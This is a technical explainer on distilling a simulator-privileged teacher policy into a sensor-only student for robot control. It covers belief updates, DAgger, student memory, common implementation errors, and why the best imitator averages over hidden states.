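# Distilling a teacher that sees the simulator's true state into a student that does not

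## Background: what a simulator knows that a deployed system does not

Privileged teacher-student distillation trains robots and other control systems in simulation. Engineers first train a teacher model on the *privileged state*, which is information that only the simulator can supply and the deployed system will not have. They then train a student model to reproduce the teacher's outputs from the sensor readings that the real machine will have.

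When a robot hand picks up a mug in simulation, the mug's exact pose (its position and orientation) is available as a short list of numbers. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) trains one grasping policy across 18 combinations of robot arm and hand, and that policy receives the object's pose directly, along with the contact forces at the fingertips. A real arm has to work from cameras and joint sensors. The cameras capture only the near side of the mug, and the fingers hide much of that once they close around it. The DexFormer team therefore distilled the policy into students for trials on a physical arm. Similarly, the teacher in *Learning Dexterous Grasping from Sparse Taxonomy Guidance* (2026) receives points from the object's whole surface, while the student receives only the points visible from a single viewpoint.

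The simulator has these facts because it needs them to compute where the mug goes next: the mug's position, its weight and its friction with the table. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulation framework for robot learning, runs thousands of copies of a scene in parallel and provides the motion of every robot in them as one array. The user sets the friction coefficients and masses. Reading the true state therefore takes almost no extra work.

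### Reward, return and imitation

A *policy* is a rule that takes the information a system has and returns an action, or probabilities over actions. In robotics today, it is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second.

*Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error. Designers write a *reward*, a number that scores each step. In DexFormer's case the reward goes up when the fingertips approach the object, when thumb and finger touch it, and when the object follows its target. The *return* is the total over one attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

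return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm runs the policy many times and adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more probable. It has no record of the correct action, so it needs many attempts, which is why most of them happen in simulation.

*Imitation learning* does not use a reward. A demonstrator (a person, a planning program or another network) supplies the action for each situation, and the learner adjusts until its outputs match those actions. *Knowledge distillation* is imitation between models, in which a student learns to match a teacher's outputs, often the full set of probabilities and not only the top choice.

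Two-phase distillation combines reinforcement learning and imitation. Engineers first train the teacher by reinforcement learning on privileged state, then freeze it and train the student to imitate it. They often use DAgger, in which the teacher supplies the correct action for situations the student reached. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) argues against this method, but its notation is the plainest available. The teacher is π_T(a | s_priv), a distribution over actions given privileged state such as object poses and velocities. The student is π_S(a | o), a distribution over the same actions for the same task, given camera images and joint readings instead.

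### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model for this situation is the *partially observable decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s. The system takes an action a, a reward r follows, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Lee (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the state must be complete enough that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not improve predictions of the next state and reward.

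A raw sensor reading often fails that test. In one of Lee's examples, a mobile robot is pulling into a docking station, and its state consists of its distance from the station and its velocity. If the sensor measures only distance, a robot drifting toward the station looks identical to one drifting away at the same distance.

In the partially observable version, the system never reads s. It receives an *observation* o with probability P(o | s) and can use only its *history* h, which consists of the observations and actions so far, or the most recent L of them when memory is limited. History is more informative than a single observation. For example, two consecutive distance readings give the docking robot a fair estimate of its velocity. But history can still leave much of the state uncertain. The *belief* b(s) = P(s | h), the probability of each hidden state given the history, measures this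 remaining uncertainty.

A belief changes in two steps after each action. The first accounts for what the action may have done to the world, and the second for what the sensors then reported.

Go back to the mug, and suppose its handle is out of the camera's sight, on either the left or the right. Earlier readings have put the belief at 80% left and 20% right. The hand now presses one finger gently against the left side. One press in ten swings the mug half round, so before any new reading arrives the chance of "left" slips to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Then the joint sensor reports that the finger stopped early. That happens nine times in ten when the handle is on the left and one time in ten when it is not. Multiplying each possibility by how well it predicts the reading gives 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.666 for left and 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.026 for right. Rescaled so that they sum to one, these become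 about 96% and 4%. Had the finger not stopped early, the same arithmetic would have left "left" at 24%. In symbols:

new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The belief holds everything that the history reveals about the present state, so a policy that acts on the belief can do as well as one that keeps the whole history. Robot policies seldom compute the belief because doing so is rarely tractable with images and continuous poses. Designers usually give the network a window of recent steps or a recurrent memory and rely on training to find a usable summary. Lee warns that memory alone is not enough, because the history must also contain informative measurements and training must teach the policy to use them.

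### Kinds of privileged state

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for robot hands, defines privileged state as information that a simulator can supply and a robot cannot. Its examples are object pose and velocity, contact forces, mass and friction. These differ considerably in how their absence affects the student, and the literature uses other kinds of privileged state as well.

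A simulator knows some quantities that real sensors measure badly or not at all. The teacher in *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026) receives a yes-or-no contact signal for every link of every finger, plus the strength of each impact. The real hand provides neither, so the student uses estimates built up over time. History tends to help a good deal, because if a joint was commanded to move and did not, the finger is probably touching something. The taxonomy-guided grasping system uses much the same evidence, reconstructing its contact signals from the last ten steps of joint states and actions.

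Physical parameters such as mass and friction stay fixed, or nearly so, for a whole attempt. A camera can easily miss them, since a steel block and a foam block can be painted the same way, but they affect how things move. Abuelsamen describes Hora, a system for rotating objects in the hand, which compresses nine properties of the object into eight numbers and estimates those eight from 30 steps of joint sensing. This kind of evidence appears only after something has happened. A walking robot's joints carry no information about a patch of ice until a foot lands on it, while a teacher that reads the friction value can shorten its stride beforehand. Whether the student can infer a parameter therefore depends partly on timing and partly on whether its own actions produce the evidence.

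The simulator also provides the state of everything outside the deployed system's view, such as the far side of an object, the ground beyond a ridge, or the room behind a wall. The system can recover these from memory if it has looked there before and nothing has moved since. If it has never looked, its belief stays close to what was typical in the training scenes. This problem is chronic for hands, because the hand blocks the camera's view of what it is handling.

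Information about the future or the goal is the hardest for a student to recover. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) trains a humanoid teacher that depends on motion capture and on a reference motion, which is a trajectory for the body to follow. The student can't infer the rest of that trajectory from past observations, except to the extent that the motion is predictable. It therefore receives joystick commands, which replace some of the missing information, along with depth images and its own joint sensing.

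Lee notes that if the teacher relies on a fact that the history cannot reveal, exact imitation may be impossible, and the student needs either a response that is robust to the unknown or an additional sensor. The *imitation gap* is the part of the shortfall that remains even when the student imitates perfectly.

### Origins, and the difference from model compression

The word "privileged" comes from statistics. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed giving a learning program the kinds of explanations and comparisons a human teacher gives, along with its training examples. Vapnik had earlier called this learning with *hidden* information. The first algorithm for it, SVM+, dates from 2006, according to Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using privileged Information*. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the 2009 paper, collects the motivating cases.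 In one, a program must judge from a biopsy image whether tissue is cancerous, and in training it also gets the pathologist's written report. In another, a program must use today's symptoms to predict a patient's condition in a year, and in training it also gets the symptoms at three, six and nine months, so privileged information included future events from early on.

The term "distillation" comes from a different line of work, which causes confusion. It usually means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the result takes less computation to run. Both models get the same input. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combines the two ideas in one procedure, called generalized distillation. Developers train a teacher on the privileged inputs and record its probabilities for each training example. They then train a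 student on the ordinary inputs to match a blend of those probabilities and the true labels. The procedure covers compression, where both models get the same inputs and the student is much simpler, and Vapnik's case, where the teacher gets richer inputs and can be simple while the student is more flexible.

Robotics often resembles Vapnik's case. The student in *ADEPT* (2026) imitates a teacher that works from state, but it receives two colour images instead, so it includes a pretrained image network. In *DexGrasp-Zero*, the two models share one architecture, and the student begins as a copy of the teacher's weights. Developers can fix a compressed model that is too small by making it bigger, but making a student bigger does not give it an input it lacks.

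Lopez-Paz and colleagues separated these problems in small experiments with linear classifiers, 200 training examples and 50 input features. In one, only three features mattered, and the teacher received just those three. The student reached 89% accuracy alone and 97% with the teacher's help, compared with the teacher's 98%. The teacher's outputs helped the student find the relevant features among its own inputs. In another experiment, the teacher received clean inputs and the student received the same inputs with random noise added. The teacher scored 90%, the student alone 68%, and the distilled student 70%, which was no significant gain. The noise was independent of anything the teacher could convey, so the teacher's outputs could not help the student correct for it. In a further experiment, the three features that mattered changed from one example to the next. Distillation again made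 little difference (roughly 56% with it and 55% without), because a linear student could not express the rule. The students in these experiments classified each example from a single input, whereas a robot that can average many noisy readings has a better chance of overcoming the noise.

Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to driving a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Their demonstrator was a planning program that used satellite positioning and an inertial unit, which together cost more than $6,000. The student was a neural network that used one camera and wheel-speed sensors costing under $500. After three rounds of imitation in which the student did part of the driving, it averaged 6.07 metres per second, compared with the demonstrator's 6.05, and completed the full minute in each of three test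 runs.

That is about as close to no loss as the technique gets, and the setting explains much of it. The track was a single fixed oval about 30 metres long, so a camera image largely determined where the car was. The wheel sensors supplied the car's speed, which an image does not give; when the team removed them, the network imitated the demonstrator less accurately. The student could therefore recover almost everything the demonstrator relied on from its own sensors. The privileged state here came from better hardware rather than a simulator; "privileged" describes a difference between two sets of inputs, wherever the richer set comes from.

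Simulators have since made the richer set of information very easy to obtain, and the technique has become routine in some fields. Of the 113 learning-based methods for dexterous manipulation in Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey, 23 distill a privileged teacher into a deployable student. The survey treats its counts as lower bounds because they don't distinguish papers that never mentioned the step from papers whose mention was missed. It also finds that growth has shifted away from training in simulation, with 22 of the 34 methods from 2025 learning from human demonstrations instead.

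## How the teacher is trained and the student taught

Learning to drive from camera images involves two problems at once: finding the other cars in the picture and deciding how to steer around them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, separated the two. They first trained a model that received the true road layout and the position of every other road user, then used it to train a second model that had only images. The second model completed every task in the original benchmark for CARLA, a driving simulator, which no earlier system had managed. Their teacher had itself learned by imitating an expert driver. In robotics the teacher usually learns from reward, and the whole procedure looks like this, with s for the privileged state and h for the history:

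```
Phase 1: the teacher
  repeat until the return stops improving:
      run the teacher π_T(a | s) in many simulated scenes
      adjust π_T by reinforcement learning
  freeze π_T

Phase 2: the student
  D ← empty set
  for round i = 1 to N:
      run the simulator; at each step the teacher acts with
          probability β_i, and otherwise the student π_S(a | h) acts
      at each step, add (h, the teacher's output at s) to D
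      fit π_S to D by minimizing the imitation loss

Test
  run π_S alone and record its return
```

Phase 2 relies on the simulator providing both the true state s and simulated sensor readings at every step. The teacher can therefore compute a training target from s at any step, even when the student is acting.

Phase 2 can take much less computation than reinforcement learning because every step comes with a complete target. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking controller for a four-legged robot. Phase 1 took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about 24 hours on a desktop machine with one graphics card, while phase 2 took 80 million steps and 3 hours. The student used no cameras, which helped keep phase 2 short.

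When the student does use cameras, the split also keeps compute-heavy image processing out of reinforcement learning. In *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (Mosbach and Behnke, 2025), a robot picks a requested object out of clutter with the help of SAM 2, a large vision model that outlines objects in images. Mosbach and Behnke considered it computationally infeasible to run SAM 2 throughout reinforcement learning. Their teacher never received images, and SAM 2 ran only in phase 2.

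### Training the teacher

*Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) is a typical case. The robot has a wheel at the end of each leg. The teacher learned to follow random velocity commands over rough simulated ground using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can shift in one update. The teacher's privileged inputs included the contact force at each foot, the slope of the ground under it, the robot's true velocity, and noise-free joint readings, which a real encoder never provides.

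Privileged inputs are useful only if they vary. If every simulated floor had the same friction, the friction value would carry no information and the teacher would not learn to use it. Kumar and colleagues drew friction coefficients between 0.05 and 4.5 and payloads up to 6 kg, and sometimes changed them during an attempt. They also had to phase in the penalties for jerky or wasteful motion, because with full penalties from the start the robot learned to stand still.

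Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that giving their policy more inputs from the simulator made training less stable. Their teacher for assembly tasks received object poses and the robot's own state over the last five steps. Only the value estimator, which predicts future reward during training and is not deployed, received further physical parameters.

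Some privileged teachers see only part of the simulator's state. Mosbach and Behnke's teacher received a box around the target object but not the object's exact shape. Adding a recurrent memory to the teacher raised its tabletop lifting success from 89.1% to 94.2%.

Freezing the teacher keeps the student's targets fixed. The freeze has to include both the network's weights and any running averages used to rescale the teacher's inputs. Otherwise the same state can produce different targets in early and late rounds.

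### What the student copies

The simplest target is the action itself. If the teacher outputs joint positions or motor commands as continuous numbers, the usual loss is the squared error, averaged over the training data:

L_action = ‖π_T(s) − π_S(h)‖²

Here π_T(s) and π_S(h) stand for the single action each model outputs. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning adds random variation to its actions to explore, so developers normally use the centre of its action distribution as the student's target.

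When the teacher's probabilities matter, the student can match the whole distribution. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L_KL = Σₐ π_T(a | s) log [π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | h)]

The KL divergence from the teacher's action distribution to the student's is zero when the two agree. If a teacher gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%, a student that gives each 50% has a loss of about 0.37, while a student that gives "left" only 0.1% has a loss of about 5.9. The loss is therefore largest when the student nearly rules out an action the teacher often takes. For continuous actions, if both distributions are bell curves with the same fixed spread σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², which is squared error up to a constant factor. With either KL divergence or squared error, a student that cannot tell two hidden states apart learns an average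 of the teacher's answers for both. Some methods add the task's reward to the loss.

**Codes for hidden physics.** Rapid Motor Adaptation transfers something other than actions. The teacher has two parts. An encoder μ takes 17 hidden quantities e: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and the local terrain height. It compresses them into a code z of 8 numbers. A base policy then takes z along with the joint readings and the previous action, and outputs joint positions. Reinforcement learning trains both parts together, so z comes to hold whatever about the hidden physics should change the robot's walk. In phase 2 the base policy stays fixed. Only a new network φ learns, and its job is to reproduce the code from the last half second of joint readings and actions:

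L_code = ‖φ(h) − μ(e)‖²

At deployment, φ replaces the encoder. In simulated tests with somewhat wider ranges of physical parameters than in training, the robot completed 73.5% of attempts with the estimated code and 76.2% with the true code.

When Kumar and colleagues tried estimating the 17 quantities directly, success fell to 56.5%, below the 62.4% of a policy trained to walk without any information about them. One likely reason is that different combinations of mass, motor strength and friction can produce nearly the same motion. An estimator of raw parameters has to distinguish between those combinations, even when the difference doesn't affect how the robot should walk.

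**Tactile codes.** Simulators model touch sensors poorly, so Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, taught their tactile student on real hardware. They first trained a policy for a robot hand in simulation, with the object's pose among its inputs. They then ran the same policy on a real hand covered with 368 touch sensors, in a work cell where cameras tracked the object. At each moment the policy's encoder produced a code from the tracked pose while the sensors recorded touch. A tactile encoder then learned to output the same code from touch and joint positions, again with squared error, after which the hand no longer needed the cameras.

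When the hand rotated a cube, the tactile student outperformed its teacher, which Chen and colleagues attribute to drift in the camera-based pose estimates. In a harder task, turning an object to a series of target orientations, the tactile student averaged 3.3 targets per trial and a student with only joint sensing averaged 2.1. Each student had ten trials and the results varied a lot, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

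**Features.** Both of these codes are activations inside the teacher's network, and developers can in principle match any hidden layer this way. If the layers differ in size, a small learned map can convert one to the other. Matching features gives the student many numbers to learn from at each step, but the loss treats them all alike. A feature may contain details that never affect the action, and the student can use its capacity to match those while a small error in another feature causes a large error in the motor command. Adding an action loss guards against this.

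**Object pose as an extra target.** A student can also have a second output that predicts where the object is:

L = L_action + λ ‖p̂(h) − p‖²

Here p is the true pose from the simulator, p̂ is the student's estimate and λ sets how much the estimate counts. The deployed robot can ignore the second output, which is there to push the image network toward features that locate the object. An action loss alone may be slow to produce those features. Squared error on an angle treats 359° and 1° as far apart, though they differ by only 2°, so Chen and colleagues represent each orientation with six numbers, which removes the jump.

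They used pose prediction only to test the student after training, by training a decoder to recover the object's orientation from the finished student's code. With touch, the average error was 0.21 radians (about 12 degrees); with joint sensing alone, it was 0.43. For the change in orientation over a short interval, the errors were 0.26 with touch and 0.95 with joint sensing alone. The tactile code therefore contained a good deal of pose information even though no loss had trained the student to encode it, and an extra pose target would probably help most for students whose codes lack that information.

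**Forecasts.** Nothing in the scheme requires the output to be an action. Suppose an operator wants a warning when a robot hand is about to drop something, and the deployed system has only a camera. A teacher that receives the true contact forces and the object's velocity can learn to output q, the probability of a drop within the next two seconds. The student outputs its own probability p from recent images, with the loss

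L_forecast = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The student could also learn directly from the simulator's record of whether the drop happened. The teacher's q is usually a less noisy target, since a grasp with a 70% chance of failing gives only a yes or a no on any one run. Averaging over hidden states is also harmless here, because the average of several probabilities is still a sensible forecast. Averaging actions is riskier, since a compromise between "steer left" and "steer right" could cause a collision. The estimator in Rapid Motor Adaptation is already a pure predictor, as it outputs eight numbers and no actions.

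### Who generates the training situations

Setting β to 1 in every round of the pseudocode gives *behavior cloning*, in which the teacher always acts and the student learns from the situations the teacher reached. This is easy to organise because developers can record all the data once and reuse it.

Suppose a student is learning to steer a small car along a lane by camera. The teacher keeps the car within a few centimetres of the centre, so every training image shows the lane in about the same place. The student copies the steering well, but once in a thousand steps it turns slightly the wrong way. This puts the car half a metre to the left, where the camera image resembles nothing in the training set. The student's next steering command is close to arbitrary and may well take the car further out.

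In the worst case, the student never recovers once it has left the lane. Over 100 steps, it would then spend an average of about 5 out of the lane. Over 1,000 steps, it would spend about 368 out of the lane, roughly 75 times as many for a drive ten times as long. A student that recovered immediately would average one step out of the lane over 1,000 steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result, which two of them had proved earlier. Let J be the total cost of a drive of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the student's error rate on situations that the teacher reached. Then

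J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. If ε is instead the error rate on situations that the student itself reached, the bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. When a single mistake is irreversible, as with a car that has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

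Ross and colleagues designed *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce the student's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. The first round is behavior cloning. In each later round, the student acts, the teacher supplies the correct action for every situation the student reaches, and the student trains again on all the data collected so far. For the lane-following car, the new data includes images from half a metre to the left, each paired with the command that steers the car back.

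One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned to imitate it from small images. With behavior cloning, more laps of data did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which collected one lap of driving per round, the controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

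Their other game, *Super Mario Bros.*, had a privileged teacher in the modern sense. The teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the student worked from features of the screen. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data contained no examples of standing right up against one, and the behavior-cloned student often got stuck there.

A privileged teacher suits DAgger well because it can easily label millions of steps, whereas a person would have to steer in response to images from a car they are not controlling. But the labels are only as good as the teacher is in the situations the student reaches. A walking teacher that rarely stumbled in training may provide poor labels when the student stumbles. Yin and colleagues' training method helps with this, although they adopted it for another reason. They started the teacher's attempts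 from many different points, with the arm reaching for the object, touching it, holding it in the air or close to the goal. The resulting teacher succeeded almost as often when random forces disturbed its starting position.

Intermediate values of β mix the two methods. In the Mario experiment, halving the teacher's share of control each round gave an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, and handing over completely after the first round gave 2,980. Ross and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this small difference. An early student spends much of its time stuck at one wall and fills the dataset with examples of it, and an occasional action from the teacher frees the student to reach something new. Reducing the teacher's share by only a tenth each round slowed learning considerably. Developers can also let the teacher run some whole attempts and the student run others.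 The humanoid system VIRAL also trains on a mixture of behavior cloning and DAgger.

The choice of which controller runs the robot during data collection matters less for a forecaster that only monitors the robot, since its mistakes do not change what happens next. The forecaster still needs training examples from the controller it will monitor after deployment. If its alarm stops the robot, its outputs do affect later situations, so the choice matters more.

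### Giving the student a memory

Friction and mass affect what the robot observes only after it acts, and even then a single observation may not be enough to tell them apart.

Suppose a hand pushes a block across a table with a force of 10 newtons and the block accelerates at 3 m/s². The acceleration is F/m − μg, where F is the force, m is the block's mass, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. The block could have a mass of 2 kg and a friction term μg of 2 m/s², or a mass of 2.5 kg and a friction term of 1 m/s². A second push at 20 newtons would distinguish the two, because the lighter block would accelerate at 8 m/s² and the heavier one at 7 m/s². To tell them apart, the student needs both pushes in its history, including the forces it applied.

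Kumar and colleagues recorded this kind of inference on a real robot. They poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and had it walk across. When the feet began to slip, two of the eight numbers in the estimated code changed and stayed changed as long as the surface was slippery. The robot crossed in 90% of runs.

The simplest memory is a stack of recent observations that the network receives together, so it has no access to anything older. Yin and colleagues' student uses the last five. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses 50 and processes them with a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the sequence to detect patterns over time.

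A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers that it updates at every step, so it can retain information indefinitely if it learns to do so in training. The wheeled-legged robot's student is a GRU, a type of recurrent network, which learned to extract what it needed from noisy readings. Its teacher had no memory. Lee and colleagues then trained a separate navigation controller that takes the GRU's internal numbers as input in place of conventional estimates of the robot's motion. A transformer keeps the observations in its window separate and learns which earlier ones to draw on at each step.

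Mosbach and Behnke compared the three on the same task. SAM 2's outlines flicker and vanish when another object blocks the view, so the student has to keep track of the target's position while the outline is missing.

| Model | Lifted, tabletop | Lifted, bin |
|---|---|---|
| Best teacher (privileged state) | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Student, transformer | 88.3% | 85.5% |
| Student, recurrent (LSTM) | 87.5% | 83.1% |
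| Student, convolution over time | 67.3% | 66.6% |

The choice of memory made a difference of about 20 percentage points, more than the remaining gap between the better students and the teacher. The imitation loss also fell as the student saw a longer history, which is consistent with the student reconstructing the hidden state.

Convolution can still work well, since a convolution over half a second of history brought Rapid Motor Adaptation within three points of its teacher. Friction affects every step, so recent history always contains evidence of it, while an object may have been out of sight for several seconds. Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference within one project. A convolutional encoder worked for spinning an object continuously about one axis. When the task was to turn the object to arbitrary targets, policies with such encoders often ended up just spinning it one way,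 and the team used a transformer instead.

Giving the policy memory also has drawbacks. When Kumar and colleagues fed the history straight into a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it produced an unnatural gait and performed poorly, and the robot's onboard computer could run it at only 10 Hz. With a separate estimator running at 10 Hz, the base policy runs at 100 Hz, using the estimator's most recent output.

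### Common implementation errors

Designers can easily leave a privileged variable in the student's input by mistake. They may remove the object's pose but keep "distance from fingertip to object", which the simulator calculates from that pose. The student then scores very well in simulation and fails on the robot. The robot's own velocity is a less obvious case. Many controllers receive it from an estimator that combines several sensors, and Lee and colleagues found that such estimators often make large errors when a wheel slips. They gave the student raw acceleration and rotation readings instead. Running the student in simulation through the robot's software interface, with no access to the simulator's other variables, is a useful check.

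Privileged state can also enter when the inputs are prepared. To run thousands of scenes without a person choosing targets, Mosbach and Behnke projected the target's true surface into the camera image and drew a tight box around it as the prompt for SAM 2. This is legitimate because a user supplies the prompt at deployment. But a user's click or phrase may be less precise than a box computed from exact geometry, and a student trained only on such boxes has had no practice with imprecise prompts.

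Delays and noise cause trouble when they differ between training and deployment. The wheeled-legged robot averaged 1.68 metres per second on its missions in Zurich, so if an image arrives a tenth of a second late, the robot has already moved about 17 centimetres. If the simulator delivers images instantly, the student learns to treat the positions in them as current, but on the real robot they will be out of date. Yin and colleagues measured the friction and delay of their real arm's joints, set the simulator to match and used the same low-level controller in both places. Random noise averages out over a history of observations, but a constant offset does not, however long the history. Lee and colleagues trained their student with both kinds of error. Mistakes in pairing images with actions are harder to notice. If the software stores each image with the teacher's action from the following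 step, the loss can still fall smoothly while the student learns to act early.

Researchers sometimes train the student only on states the teacher reaches, to avoid the extra computing needed to render images for a student that is still learning. Kumar and colleagues rejected this approach for their walking robot because an estimator trained only on smooth walking would be unprepared for the deviations that are common after deployment. They began with an untrained estimator in control, let the robot stumble, and paired each stumble with the true code.

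Yin and colleagues trained students by behavior cloning on the teacher's attempts alone, using 80,000 attempts for image-based students. In simulation, the success rate fell from 95% for the teacher to 55% for the student at inserting a peg, from 94% to 44% at screwing in a table leg, and only from 90% to 84% at sliding a drawer into a cabinet. Behavior cloning may account for only part of the loss, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the situations in the training data from the difficulty of working from images. More data was still improving the students when Yin and colleagues reached the limit of their computing budget. They name DAgger and reinforcement learning directly from images as the methods to try next.

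## Why a student without the hidden state cannot fully match its teacher

When the teacher's action depends on something the student's history does not determine, the student learns an average of the teacher's actions, and neither more data nor a larger network changes that. A small example shows how much worse this average can perform than the teacher.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a table, and a robot hand gets one reach. It scores 1 for reaching to the correct side and 0 otherwise. The teacher reads the object's position from the simulator, so it scores 1.00. The student has a camera that indicates the correct side 80% of the time.

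Always following the camera scores 0.80, and no policy limited to the camera can do better. That makes it the *best deployable policy*, the one with the highest return among policies that use only the history. In the training examples where the camera indicated left, the teacher reached left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. A student that matches these proportions scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This student is the *ideal distillate*, which has unlimited data and imitates the teacher perfectly, but it scores lower than the simple rule of following the camera.

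### Why the best imitator averages

The same thing happens in general, and the proof is short. Fix a history h with belief b(s), and let q be the student's action probabilities after that history. Let π̄ be the teacher's probabilities averaged over the belief:

π̄(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π_T(a | s)

The KL loss compares π_T with q inside a logarithm. Writing log(π_T / q) as log(π_T / π̄) + log(π̄ / q) splits the expected loss in two:

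Σₛ b(s) KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ q) = Σₛ b(s) KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ q)

Only the last term contains q. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when q = π̄, so the best imitator plays the average. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves this result and calls it "policy averaging". *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2021) proves a version that also covers DAgger, where the student's own behavior determines which situations enter the average.

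The other term is the loss that remains. Averaged over histories, it equals the *conditional mutual information* I(A; S | O), where A is the teacher's action, S the hidden state and O everything the student receives. This quantity measures how much someone who already has O would learn about the teacher's action by being told S:

I(A; S | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | S, O)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For the hand, the teacher's action has an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits given the camera alone. Adding the object's position reduces this to zero, so the leftover loss is 0.72 bits.

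The student's parameters do not appear in this expression, so *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) concludes that training the student cannot reduce this leftover loss. The paper also argues that the loss corrupts the training updates, but it cannot bias the average update, because its gradient with respect to the student's parameters is zero. It does add noise, because each update uses the teacher's answer for one particular hidden state, which may be far from the teacher's average answer.

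Squared error gives the same result for continuous actions. If the student outputs a single action a, and m(h) is the teacher's action averaged over the belief, then

Σₛ b(s) ‖π_T(s) − a‖² = Σₛ b(s) ‖π_T(s) − m(h)‖² + ‖m(h) − a‖²

Under squared error, the student's best output a is m(h), the mean of the teacher's output given what the student has observed, h. The leftover loss is the conditional variance of the teacher's output. Suppose the object lies 10 cm to the left or right of the table's centre, and the camera indicates right with an 80% chance of being correct. The student aims at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 cm to the right, with a leftover loss of 64 cm². That aim point is at least 4 cm from the object, so if the fingers have to come within 3 cm of it, the student always misses and scores zero. A student that outputs probabilities and samples its aim from them scores 0.68.

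Real students also have losses that training can reduce. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these from the loss that training cannot reduce, for a robot policy whose teacher sees later camera frames from a recorded demonstration. Its KL loss has three terms. The first measures how much the teacher's actions depend on the later frames, given everything available now. The second measures what the student loses by compressing the current images into a few feature vectors, and the third is the student's remaining error in matching the average. A bigger or better-trained network can reduce the last two.

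The leftover loss also varies between situations. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) studied a method in which one language model is both teacher and student, and the teacher's prompt includes a worked solution. They cut the student's attempts short and had the model continue from the same point with and without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, a small model reached the correct answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without. When the attempt had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. The solution therefore helped most where the student was already going wrong, which is also where it most needs advice it can use. Hossain and colleagues also proved that the averaged policy is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. In the hand example, the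 teacher puts all its probability on one action, while the student splits its choices 80 to 20.

In an extreme case, a teacher that is always correct can teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the model writes a string of binary digits, which is correct if all the digits are the same. The student initially chooses each digit at random with equal probability, so it gets a ten-digit string right once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's string and outputs that digit at every position, so its own strings are always correct. But before the student writes each digit, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the digits so far. Averaged over those two possibilities, the teacher's output matches the student's existing random choice, so training changes nothing. The student could succeed every time without the teacher's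 information by choosing its first digit at random and repeating it.

### What averaging costs

A second camera frame improves the ideal distillate but not the best deployable policy. If its errors are independent of the first frame's, the two frames agree 68% of the time, and the belief in the side they indicate is then 94%. When they disagree, the belief returns to 50–50. The ideal distillate's score rises to about 0.765, and the leftover KL loss falls from 0.72 to 0.54 bits, because the student's belief is more extreme and averaging does less damage. The best deployable policy still scores 0.80, because a second frame that disagrees with the first only produces a tie. A third frame raises the best deployable policy to 0.90 and the ideal distillate to 0.83.

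One repair is for the student to always take its most probable action. This works in the one-frame example, where the student follows the camera and scores 0.80, because both mistakes lose the same reward. If an object on the right were worth 5 and one on the left were worth 1, the student should reach right even when the camera indicates left, because reaching right earns 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 on average and reaching left earns 0.8. The teacher reaches for the object whatever its value, so its actions contain no information about the values.

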